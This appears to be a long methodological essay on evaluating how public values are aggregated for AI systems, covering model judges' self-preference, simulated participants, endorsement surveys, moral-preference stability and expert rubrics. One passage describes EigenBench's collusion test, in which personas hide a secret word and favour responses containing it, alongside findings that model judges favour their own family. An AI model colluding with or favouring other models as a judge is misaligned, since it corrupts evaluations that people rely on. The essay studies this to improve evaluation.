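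The best current measurement of the plainest case, a model judging its own answers, comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, using two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the study took the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model.

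Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent the bias. When the researchers revealed the names on a subset of 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. When they removed the scoring criteria, the bias stayed at about the same level, 1.26 places. The judges were presumably responding to something in the text itself, such as style, layout or the kind of evidence an answer cites.

Even the size of the favouritism depends on how one measures it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Raw scores mix up favouritism with strictness, because a judge that gives low scores to all answers will also give low scores to its own. Ranks avoid this, although they still compare each judge only with the other seven models. A blinded review by physicians would supply an outside reference, but it is incomplete.

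A model judge can favour text written by other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge saw its own output. The researchers again fixed the answers and varied the judge, because a judge may pick its own family more often simply when that family writes better answers. Comparing how often each judge picked its own family and the others makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. With the answers fixed, Yi's won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model judged and 42.1% when the other families did. All four families won more often when judged by their own models, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma).

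Awuni and colleagues then checked whether real differences in quality could explain the lift. Two human annotators had agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 items, and adding those verdicts to the analysis left the family effect essentially unchanged. A judge assigns roughly twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and allowing for this familiarity reduced the effect by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity causes it. The most practical finding for anyone choosing between aggregation methods is that the make-up of the judging panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across families. Swapping the order of the two answers had an even larger effect, reversing the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, which the researchers had to count as ties.

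### Whether the favouritism is deserved

A strong model acting as a judge may choose its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On pairs of mathematics answers where exactly one was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

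In the cases that matter most for an evaluator, where its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the same model still preferred its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible. If a judge wrote the correct answer in 96 of 100 pairs, each with one correct answer, it could choose its own answer every time without reading anything and be right 96% of the time, while missing all four of its mistakes. So the 97% alone is weak evidence that the model judges carefully. Chen and colleagues also found that judges wrongly preferred their own answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, which is an easy improvement to make.

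All this needs an answer key, and a common substitute is the consensus of several other models. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined self-preference as the gap between the win rate a judge gives its own responses and the win rate three strong models give them. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. They checked the three-model reference against human annotators on 100 items. The two agreed on 74, and their overall win rates differed by three points. That is close enough to reveal a 40-point bias, but a two-point bias is smaller than the reference's own difference from the human annotators.

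On a question of values, an evaluator cannot distinguish deserved from undeserved self-preference. A model that tends to advise parents to find out why a boy avoids his homework will write response B and then rank it first. This may be bias, or it may reflect a consistent and sensible view about children. Either way, the ranking tells the evaluator nothing she couldn't already learn from the draft.

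### How closely model judges match people

The natural remedy is to check model judges against human judges on the same task. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced the most relevant dataset, DeliberationBank. It contains 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten public questions, and summaries of those opinions by five language models. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. The paper then tested how well off-the-shelf language models could reproduce these ratings when given the same opinions and summaries.

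No off-the-shelf model reached a correlation of 0.4 with the human ratings on any of the four qualities, and the better results were around 0.30 to 0.37. A later comparison in the same work averages over all four qualities, and the best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.20. That average is a better guide to how model judges typically did than 0.4, which is about twice as high.

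Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the ratings. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so the data can't show how low the noise ceiling is.

The researchers also trained a small model on 3,600 of the human ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the remaining 900, and it ran hundreds of times faster than most of the large models. This is a fair test of whether the model can predict ratings. They then used it to grade 18 summarisers, which makes a bigger claim for it. To support this, they report a rank correlation of 0.70 between its ordering of the five original summarisers and the human ordering. A random ordering of five items would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

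That caveat affects the work's most interesting result, which is that the trained judge rated summaries as representing minority opinions less well than others. On a question about tariffs, the gap between people who thought their view was unusual and everyone else was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Splitting the opinions at random produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance alone does not explain the larger gap. But the finding depends on the judge's ratings of representativeness, and its ranking of summarisers matched people's least well on that quality (0.60). People who hold minority views could check the finding by rating the summaries themselves.

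### Agreement among models

If one model is a poor judge, a large and varied group of them might do better. EigenBench applies this idea in a benchmark where models judge one another against a written constitution. It uses their verdicts to score each model, sets each model's weight as a judge equal to its score, and repeats this until the scores stop changing. Chang and colleagues justify this with the premise that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether others fit it. With a constitution about kindness, the models scored as kindest would have the most influence on the kindness scores. Since the scores come from the models' own verdicts, they cannot validate themselves, and much of the evidence for them has to come from the two outside checks.

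For the first check, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared the models' responses on about 50 scenarios each. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people's scores and 0.3130 between a person's scores and a model's. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate human judgements about as well as humans approximate one another. However, the printed formula for the human figure includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven self-comparisons, the average distance between people is about 0.37, so the models are closer to people than people are to each other.

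A model can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other without being right about kindness. Each person's scores come from only about 400 comparisons and contain a lot of noise, which enters twice when two people are compared but only once when a person is compared with a model. A judge with middling opinions will also be fairly close to everybody, just as the mean of a set of numbers is closer to a typical member than two typical members are to each other.

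For the second check, EigenBench ranked 15 models by how well they answer GPQA's difficult science questions and came within 12 adjacent swaps of the true order, a correlation of 0.77. It was less accurate near the top, where it placed the fourth-best model first and the third-best model eighth. The ranking was still far better than chance because a science question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that know the answer tend to agree, while those that don't tend to give different answers.

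A value question may have no right answer for competent models to converge on, and shared training can produce agreement by itself. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models from six families showed signs of this even on factual questions. For each pair, the researchers estimated how often both models would fail if their errors were independent, given each question's difficulty. They then looked for extra joint failures, especially on easy questions, and for cases where both models chose the same wrong option. Pairs that shared more errors also tended to endorse more wrong answers when one judged the other, with correlations of about 0.5. Giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors improved accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. But finding which errors overlap requires an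 answer key, so nobody can make the same correction directly for judgements about kindness.

Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate collusion by adding as many as five copies of a persona told to put a secret word in its responses and to prefer any response that contained it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, although the three honest personas kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. The colluders did not always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would let a colluding majority dominate. Awuni and colleagues found that models from one family favour each other even without such instructions.

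### Simulated participants

The last way an evaluation can become circular is by replacing the participants with a language model. Asking a model to play 1,000 people is much less expensive than asking 1,000 real people to compare two moral graphs. In a simulation where a researcher gives artificial voters fixed preferences, the researcher knows which option is best because those preferences determine it. But a language model playing a retired nurse from Ohio has no such preferences on record, so the evaluator can only hope that it answers as the nurse would.

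*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of models with people who had taken part in real citizens' assemblies, on 12 topics such as climate policy, healthcare and bioethics. Five copies of a model, or five different models, discussed a topic for two rounds. Before and after the discussion, they completed the same survey as the human participants, rating a list of considerations and ranking policy options. Combining the 12 topics with 11 combinations of models, three sets of instructions and five repetitions gave 1,980 runs. A third of these had no discussion and served as a baseline.

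The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, close to the 2.98 scored by participants in a European deliberative poll. But the models' opinions varied much less than people's. The average distance between two participants' survey answers was about 6.5 among models and 18.8 among people. Discussion brought people slightly closer together, by 1.2, and moved the models slightly further apart. Even groups that mixed models from different developers started at about 9.5, half the human figure.

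An evaluator who tested aggregation methods on such simulated stand-ins could draw badly wrong conclusions. Methods differ mainly in how they treat disagreement, so a population with a third of the usual disagreement would make them look more alike than they are. In the homework example, the choice between A and B depends on 49 people who rank A last. If the simulated parents all lean towards talking to the boy, every method returns B, and the evaluator can't tell which method handles a divided public better.

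Flechtner tried to fix this by instructing each model to hold a particular set of views. In 60 further discussions on three topics, the models were given personas drawn from clusters of real participants' answers. Diversity at the start rose to 27.7, well above the human level. Human assemblies typically develop a more consistent shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the policies, but these groups did not. In the assemblies, people's policy preferences converged more than their views on the considerations did. The models with personas came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy preferences barely changed. Sixty discussions with two models are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an evaluator can prompt a model to start with a real person's views without making those views change as the person's would.

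## Asking participants whether the result represents them

An evaluator can also show the real participants the collective result and ask whether it represents their view, whether it is fair, or whether they could accept it. Agreement of this kind is called *endorsement*. The wording matters because one person can answer the three questions differently. Someone who ranked the firm rule last might say that the rule doesn't represent her view, that a 51 to 49 vote was a fair way to choose it, and that she could accept a chatbot that follows it.

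Asking participants whether they endorse the result is a better test than checking whether it agrees with their votes, because they are judging something they had not seen when they voted. Even if 90% of participants agreed with each statement in a constitution, they might find it a poor guide for a chatbot once they read the whole document. Endorsement can also be higher than the votes suggest. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a group statement that doesn't fully match their own view because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a form of "settled disagreement".

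Participants' answers are only partly independent of the method being judged. People who have spent an hour on a task like to think the hour was worthwhile, and paid participants may guess which answer the researchers hope for. If the process changed participants' minds, they also judge its result by the views it gave them.

In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues used a forerunner of the AI mediator to check whether participants approved of its statements merely out of politeness. For some groups, they secretly had it write the statement from only some members' opinions. The members it left out were more likely to disagree with the statement, so approval depended at least partly on whether the system had used a person's opinion.

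### The moral graph survey

The 500 Americans in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three prompts: the parent's homework question, a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, or a request to describe the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants.

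The researchers also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours from the final graph, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise. They asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said yes. The paper's abstract reports this as 89% who thought the final moral graph was fair, which is a bigger claim, since each person saw only three of its 85 values. An appendix describes the same 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a different result, because a participant could easily think her value's position was fair without preferring the winner.

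The 89.1% may also measure less than it seems to. The survey question about representation that the paper quotes covers only the participant's own input, namely whether the values they "submitted and voted for" expressed what they care about. High scores suggest that the chatbot interviewed people well, and people who opened with ideological slogans gave scores as high as everyone else's. But the scores don't measure whether the final result represents participants, and would have been the same if the researchers had discarded half the cards afterwards.

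For comparison, they ran two deliberations on Polis with 300 people each. One repeated the exercise behind the public constitution, with the same question and the first 25 of its opening statements. The other used the abortion prompt and took its opening statements from the moral graph participants' first chat messages. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question. The researchers deserve credit for running controls, but the conditions differed in more than the aggregation method. Moral graph participants had a personal conversation with a chatbot that reworded their value until they were satisfied, while Polis participants voted on short statements. That attention could raise the scores even if the researchers then picked the winning values at random. A cleaner test would give everyone the same interview and then randomly assign them to judge the results of different methods.

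GPT-4's stories may also have swayed participants' answers. To write one, the model worked out what two values had in common, what the second clarified about the first, and how a person's attention would change. In one example, a character who has tried to instil discipline realises that curiosity can drive achievement more powerfully. Participants therefore read an argument that the character had become wiser just before they said whether he had. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

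They also found only one small cycle in the graph, which might suggest that participants had consistent views. But if GPT-4's stories consistently favour curiosity over discipline, the stories alone could produce an orderly graph. An evaluator could check this by giving half the participants a story in which the character moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also call that change wiser, the vote depended on the story.

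A published interview from the trial shows a simpler way approval can mislead. A participant who considered abortion murder saw a card about helping users adhere to their religion, and objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and she then accepted it for conversations with fellow Christians. But the moral graph pools everyone's cards into a single target, so she had approved something other than what the researchers were building.

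The survey left out two things that Klingefjord and colleagues consider part of legitimacy: whether people felt that the right group had been consulted, and what they thought of the behaviour of a model trained on the graph. The researchers were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph at the time, to find out whether users would prefer it. Without that evidence, the 89% measures only what participants thought of a small part of a data structure that few people will ever see.

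### The AI mediator against human mediators

In their main test of the Habermas Machine, their AI mediator, Tessler and colleagues had participants compare its statements with ones written by people. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member wrote a group statement and was offered a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The AI wrote another. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

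That is a modest advantage over ordinary people with some training, and it might not hold against professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants tended to rate longer statements higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, people still agreed more with the AI's statements.

155 outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative, and better at capturing the majority's view. The article's summary says they also rated the statements higher for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results don't really support this. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The closest result to a finding about fairness is that they thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

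Participants also preferred statements that the AI had revised after their critiques to its first attempts, by between 64% and 68%. To test whether this was only because they had put work into the critiques, the researchers recruited 245 more people and had all of them write critiques. They then showed them some statements that the AI mediator had written using the critiques and some that it had written without them. Groups still ranked the statements that used their critiques above the others. Since participants had put in the same effort before seeing either kind, a wish to justify that effort can't explain the difference.

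The process produced statements and also changed opinions. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after AI mediation, but did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

This makes the endorsement ratings harder to interpret, because some people were judging the statement by views they had only just formed. Participants reported moving closer to the group in 30.1% of cases and not changing their view in 60.3%. In 66.6% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. The last two figures must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases a person who reported no change of view still preferred the group's words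 to their own. Perhaps the mediator expressed their opinion better than they could in five minutes, but a fluent paragraph may also be easy to agree with.

To see how the mediator treated minorities, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights describe the position of the text but don't measure how many people in the minority felt represented. As opinions shifted, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

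In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the mediator's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election inside it. But they trained the system to maximise endorsement, so endorsement is both the target and the test. The comparison with human mediators is still fair, since they were also paid for winning endorsement, but it can't show that endorsement was the right target.

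*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. It cites Volpe's (2025) objection that Habermas himself never treated consensus as the goal towards which deliberation should be structured. In practice, a statement can also win approval by being vague. Klingefjord and colleagues found that the public constitution included an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone would object to but which gives a model almost no guidance.

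Participants also don't choose what they are asked to approve. The moral graph study received support from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to have a say in AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) drew on interviews with some of the teams and identified several assumptions that the teams shared but rarely stated. A team that surveys participants about its own method is unlikely to uncover such assumptions, because it won't ask about them.

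### Whose approval, and how to add it up

Only contributors can say whether a result represents what they meant, but they may want to justify the effort they put in, and the process may have changed their opinions. Fresh raters avoid both problems, but they can say only whether the result is acceptable to them or seems fair. DeliberationBank has some of the advantages of both, since its raters wrote their own opinion on the question before they judged a summary of other people's opinions. An evaluator with the budget should ask both groups and report their answers separately.

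Some researchers don't ask participants to judge the result. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It compares ten ways of producing a single statement and finds a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how useful it would be to a policymaker. That fits the worry about vague statements, but the scores came from two language models and covered ten deliberations. The agents also wrote more similar opinions when they worked from a stored profile than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles began with the same phrase.

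The evaluator must next choose how to combine the ratings. Suppose the 100 people from the homework example rate two replies from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (fully acceptable). The firm rule gets a 7 from 51 people and a 3 from the other 49. A mixed reply, which asks about the boy's reasons before setting a rule, gets a 5 from everyone.

| Measure | Firm rule | Mixed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.04 | 5.00 |
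| Share who rate it 5 or higher | 51% | 100% |
| Average in the less satisfied group | 3 | 5 |

The firm rule has the best average but does much worse on the other two measures. Bakker and colleagues faced the same choice in the mediator's forerunner, where they tried rules ranging from weighting everyone's preferences equally to considering only the member who disagreed most. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that such rules assume strength of feeling can be compared directly between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. An evaluator who averages endorsement ratings makes the same assumption.

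Judging a result by its least satisfied group can make it look worse than it is. Suppose 80% of people in each of ten groups would endorse a result, and the evaluator asks 30 people from each. The lowest endorsement rate will usually be around 69% by chance, although no group is really less satisfied than the others. The evaluator should therefore define the groups before she sees the ratings and recruit enough people from each. If she uses the single least satisfied person instead, one careless answer can determine the evaluation.

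The ratings also depend on when participants are asked. Before any discussion, they may not understand the reasons for the result. Afterwards, their ratings partly measure how persuasive the process was. Asking at both times at least shows how much of the approval existed before the discussion, and asking again some weeks later would show how much of it lasts.

Finally, an evaluator can ask one question or use a tested scale. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, began with 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier studies. They shortened the list using help from experts and ratings from 607 users, then confirmed the structure of the final 13 items with another 259 people. The items form two groups, one about whether a system understands what matters to the user and one about whether its actions reflect what matters to them. This distinction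 would have been useful in the moral graph survey, where people may have felt that the chatbot understood them regardless of what happened to their values afterwards.

The scale can't simply replace that survey, because it measures how one user sees the behaviour of one AI system. But several items would make answers about a collective result more reliable too. If *r* is the reliability of a single item, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, the reliability of *k* comparable items together is

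kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, six items have a reliability of about 0.86. Adding more items won't help if they all measure the wrong thing.

### The same question on another day

Endorsement ratings can only be as stable as the judgments of the people who give them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to a moral question when nothing relevant has changed. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, given details such as the years of life each would gain. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

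In the larger study, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on the easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six cases. The samples were small (the other study analysed 19 people) and nobody had a personal stake in the decision. Still, the figures are close to those in an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), where 8% to 20% of people changed their answer about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

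These figures imply a noise ceiling. A model that always predicted each participant's usual choice would still miss 12% to 14% of their answers on the controversial cases. Two answers by the same person to the same case match even less often, because either one may be the unusual one. If a person makes the usual choice with probability *s* each time, independently, the chance of a match is s² + (1 − s)². For a case with average stability of 86.4%, the chance of a match is about 81% after allowing for the spread between participants.

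Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because people took longer over their unusual answers and wavered more when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent between the patients. Whatever the reason, the wavering is concentrated in the close cases where the aggregation methods disagree.

A larger crowd reduces this problem, as it does sampling error. If the 100 people in the homework example wavered as much as these participants did, B would win a second vote about a third of the time. With 10,000 people and the same split, B would win less than 2% of the time, provided people waver independently.

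Boerstler and colleagues studied choices between patients, which may be more or less stable than approval of a collective result. The moral graph survey came right after the exercise, and Tessler and colleagues collected their final ratings at the end of the session. Asking even a hundred of the same people again two weeks later would be an inexpensive way to learn how stable their approval is.

### Judgements after deliberation

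A stricter reference uses the judgements people reach after they have had time to learn about a question and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to measure such judgements. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if everyone had a good opportunity to consider the question.

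To use this as a reference, an evaluator could have a new sample of parents spend a weekend talking with teachers, child psychologists and families who have tried both approaches, then compare the parents' conclusions with the result of each aggregation method. Because these parents would not have seen any of the results, they would have no effort of their own to justify and no reason to be polite about anyone's method. If most of them came to favour exploring the boy's reasons, a method that returned the firm rule would have reproduced a first impression that changed with discussion.

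The main obstacle is scale. Fishkin describes a trilemma in which reformers can usually achieve only two of political equality, mass participation and deliberation. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues place deliberative polls among the methods that achieve equality and deliberation but are hard to extend to large groups. A poll can settle only a handful of questions, far fewer than the millions a chatbot receives. The organisers also choose the briefing materials and the experts, which could bias the reference.

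Deliberated judgements also have to be reliable. Tessler and colleagues have some evidence on this from a 2023 citizens' assembly, in which 200 people, representative of the UK population, met online for three weekly sessions. Small groups separately discussed the same nine questions with the AI mediator. On five of the questions, the researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

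That is encouraging, but the assembly had no expert testimony, and every group used the same mediator. A bias in the mediator's statements could have pushed all the groups the same way. The researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved. Comparing groups that deliberated with different mediators, or with none, would be a stronger test.

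In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a way around the problem of scale. Researchers would record real groups deliberating about values, train a language model to imitate them, and use the model to simulate deliberations on questions that no group has discussed. They could test the model on questions kept out of its training by comparing its conclusions with those of real groups. The proposal depends on this test because, as Flechtner found, simulated groups can differ greatly from human ones.

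The researchers would need to give each of those questions to at least two groups of real people, to see how much the groups agree. It would also help if different organisers ran the test deliberations. If the same people choose the experts and briefing materials for both training and testing, a model that has learned their slant will look as though it has learned what the public thinks.

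## Expert judgement as the reference

Experts brief the participants in a deliberative poll, but an evaluator can also ask experts to grade a method's results. Members of the public give their judgements, the method combines those judgements, and experts who took no part in either step rate the result, ideally without knowing which method produced it. These experts are then as independent as fresh raters from the public.

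But "expert" can mean several things. A child psychologist knows what tends to happen when parents set a firm rule, so she can judge whether the advice is likely to work. Her training doesn't cover how much the boy's resentment of the rule should count. An ethicist is trained in moral argument and can judge whether the advice overlooks someone's interests. Parents who have had the same fight with their own son, or adults who were once the son in such a fight, have expertise by experience and know what it is like to live with the advice.

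### Objectives from the public, rules from clinicians

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) built a method around this division of labour. They worry that people who rate a chatbot's replies mix up what they want with what they expect to happen. A rater may want a user in a health crisis to survive but, lacking medical training, prefer a reply that lowers the user's chances. The researchers therefore asked the public about aims and asked mental health experts how to achieve them.

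The study covered three groups of prompts, from general questions about mental health to emergencies. For each group, about 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should achieve or avoid. GPT-4 condensed their best-supported statements into objectives, such as "The user avoids impulsive actions", and seven mental health experts refined the wording. About 300 other members of the public then voted. The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support overall, and at least 92% in every demographic group.

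The experts also helped to write between 9 and 27 rules for each group of prompts. One rule tells the chatbot to avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as leaving a partner. For each rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average over all objectives gave the rule its weight, *w*. GPT-4o then scored how well a reply followed each rule, with *f* running from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the reply's overall score was

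Σ w f / Σ w

Several mental health experts rated each of 65 replies on how well it served the objectives. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.841 with the rule-based scores. The scores ranked a positively rated reply above a negatively rated one 96.4% of the time. With a sample of 65, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.90.

This is good evidence that the rules, as GPT-4o applies them, track what clinicians think will serve the objectives. It doesn't show that the objectives are the right ones, a claim that rests on the public vote. It also doesn't show that the replies help anyone, since the clinicians predicted effects on users rather than observing them. The experts had also helped shape the objectives and the rules. If the same seven people rated the replies, the correlation partly measures how consistently they apply their own opinions, so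 a repeat of the study should use clinicians who did not help shape the rules.

The public's near-unanimity is also less informative than it looks, because people can want everything on a list and still disagree about which objective should take priority when two conflict. Nearly everyone wants the boy to do his homework and to trust his parents, for example. Konya and colleagues had participants rank the objectives, but the formula for a rule's weight counts all objectives equally. A clinician who rates a reply against the whole list has to decide for herself how to weigh the objectives, and the public did not vote on her weighting.

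### Expertise by experience

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the moral graph would bring the values of people with relevant experience to the top without anyone naming the experts in advance. To test this, they used a language model to search the interviews about the abortion prompt for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. They found 60 conversations, containing 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

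The test is sound in principle, because a participant's life experience doesn't depend on how the researchers count votes. But the paper's abstract says that expert values "often" rise to the top, and one value on one prompt can't support that. Some of the other 19 values from people with the same experience may have fallen. "Informed Autonomy" may also have been popular with participants who had never faced the decision, in which case expertise wouldn't explain its rise. The language model could also have misclassified conversations, for instance by counting a participant who was talking about a friend.

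A stronger test would track all 20 values, compare them with values from participants without the experience, and have people check the transcripts. The evaluator would still be assuming that experience makes someone's view wiser. That is plausible, but people who had faced this decision came away with many different values, so the evaluator would still have to decide which to follow.

### Are there moral experts?

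The best argument for treating ethicists as a reference is that moral reasoning is partly a skill. Someone who has spent 20 years studying consent or punishment has seen most of the arguments, notices considerations that others miss, and can tell when two of her judgements conflict. Other people can often check her work even if they couldn't have done it themselves. If she points out that the boy may be avoiding his homework because he can't do it, anyone can see why that matters. Earlier studies found that philosophers do unusually well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than schoolteachers do.

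The best argument against using expert judgement as the reference is that people acquire reliable judgement through feedback, and ethicists get very little. A doctor often learns whether her patient recovered, but an ethicist doesn't find out whether she was right about euthanasia. Ethicists with similar training also disagree, and it is hard to see how anyone could pick out the reliable ones without first answering the moral question.

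Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say that a defender of philosophers' moral intuitions has to show that these intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors are less likely to sway them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the second requirement by changing the order in which people read pairs of moral puzzles. In one well-known pair, a person can save five people from a runaway train, in one puzzle by diverting it towards one man and in the other by pushing a man into its path. The order shifted philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

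*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about other ways of describing the case. Philosophers were as susceptible as the others to the order of the puzzles and to whether a description of a disease programme mentioned the people it would save or the people who would die. Neither the delay nor expertise on these particular puzzles reduced the effects.

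These results are strong evidence against using ethicists' quick verdicts as an answer key. They are much weaker evidence about the arguments an ethicist would write down after a day's thought. An evaluator can vary the order of the replies between experts so that the order doesn't favour one method. This won't show which order produces the better verdict.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The 900 American raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. The study measured only how the advice seemed to readers, though a news report on it carried the headline *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human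 experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

Readers may be able to recognise good advice that they couldn't have written. They may also be responding to fluent prose, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about an earlier comparison between GPT-4 and undergraduates. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tries to reduce this problem by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Even with style controlled, lay ratings can establish who the moral experts are only if lay people are already good judges of moral advice, in which case an evaluator has less need of the experts.

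### Grading against an expert's checklist

Experts can specify what good reasoning should include without judging the conclusion. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric lists at least 20 criteria, such as naming a particular person the decision affects, with weights from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each rubric and could add or change criteria. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets.

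When two experts graded the same responses, they agreed well on whether the criteria were met, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That figure doesn't measure whether two experts working separately would write similar rubrics, which matters more for a dispute about values.

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. But this test would miss the most obvious kind of bias, where a rubric favours its writer's preferred conclusion. Suppose every rubric gives 0.64 to an argument for that conclusion and 0.44 to an argument for the other. Since the first group's conclusions were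 random, each group would argue for the preferred side about half the time, and both would average about 0.54.

The wording of a rubric can also matter more than the differences between the models it grades. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the criteria that failed, and a second model reviewed the changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Every model gained at least 16.8 points, which is more than the 11.7 points that had separated the best from the worst. The top three and bottom three kept their places, but most of the others changed position.

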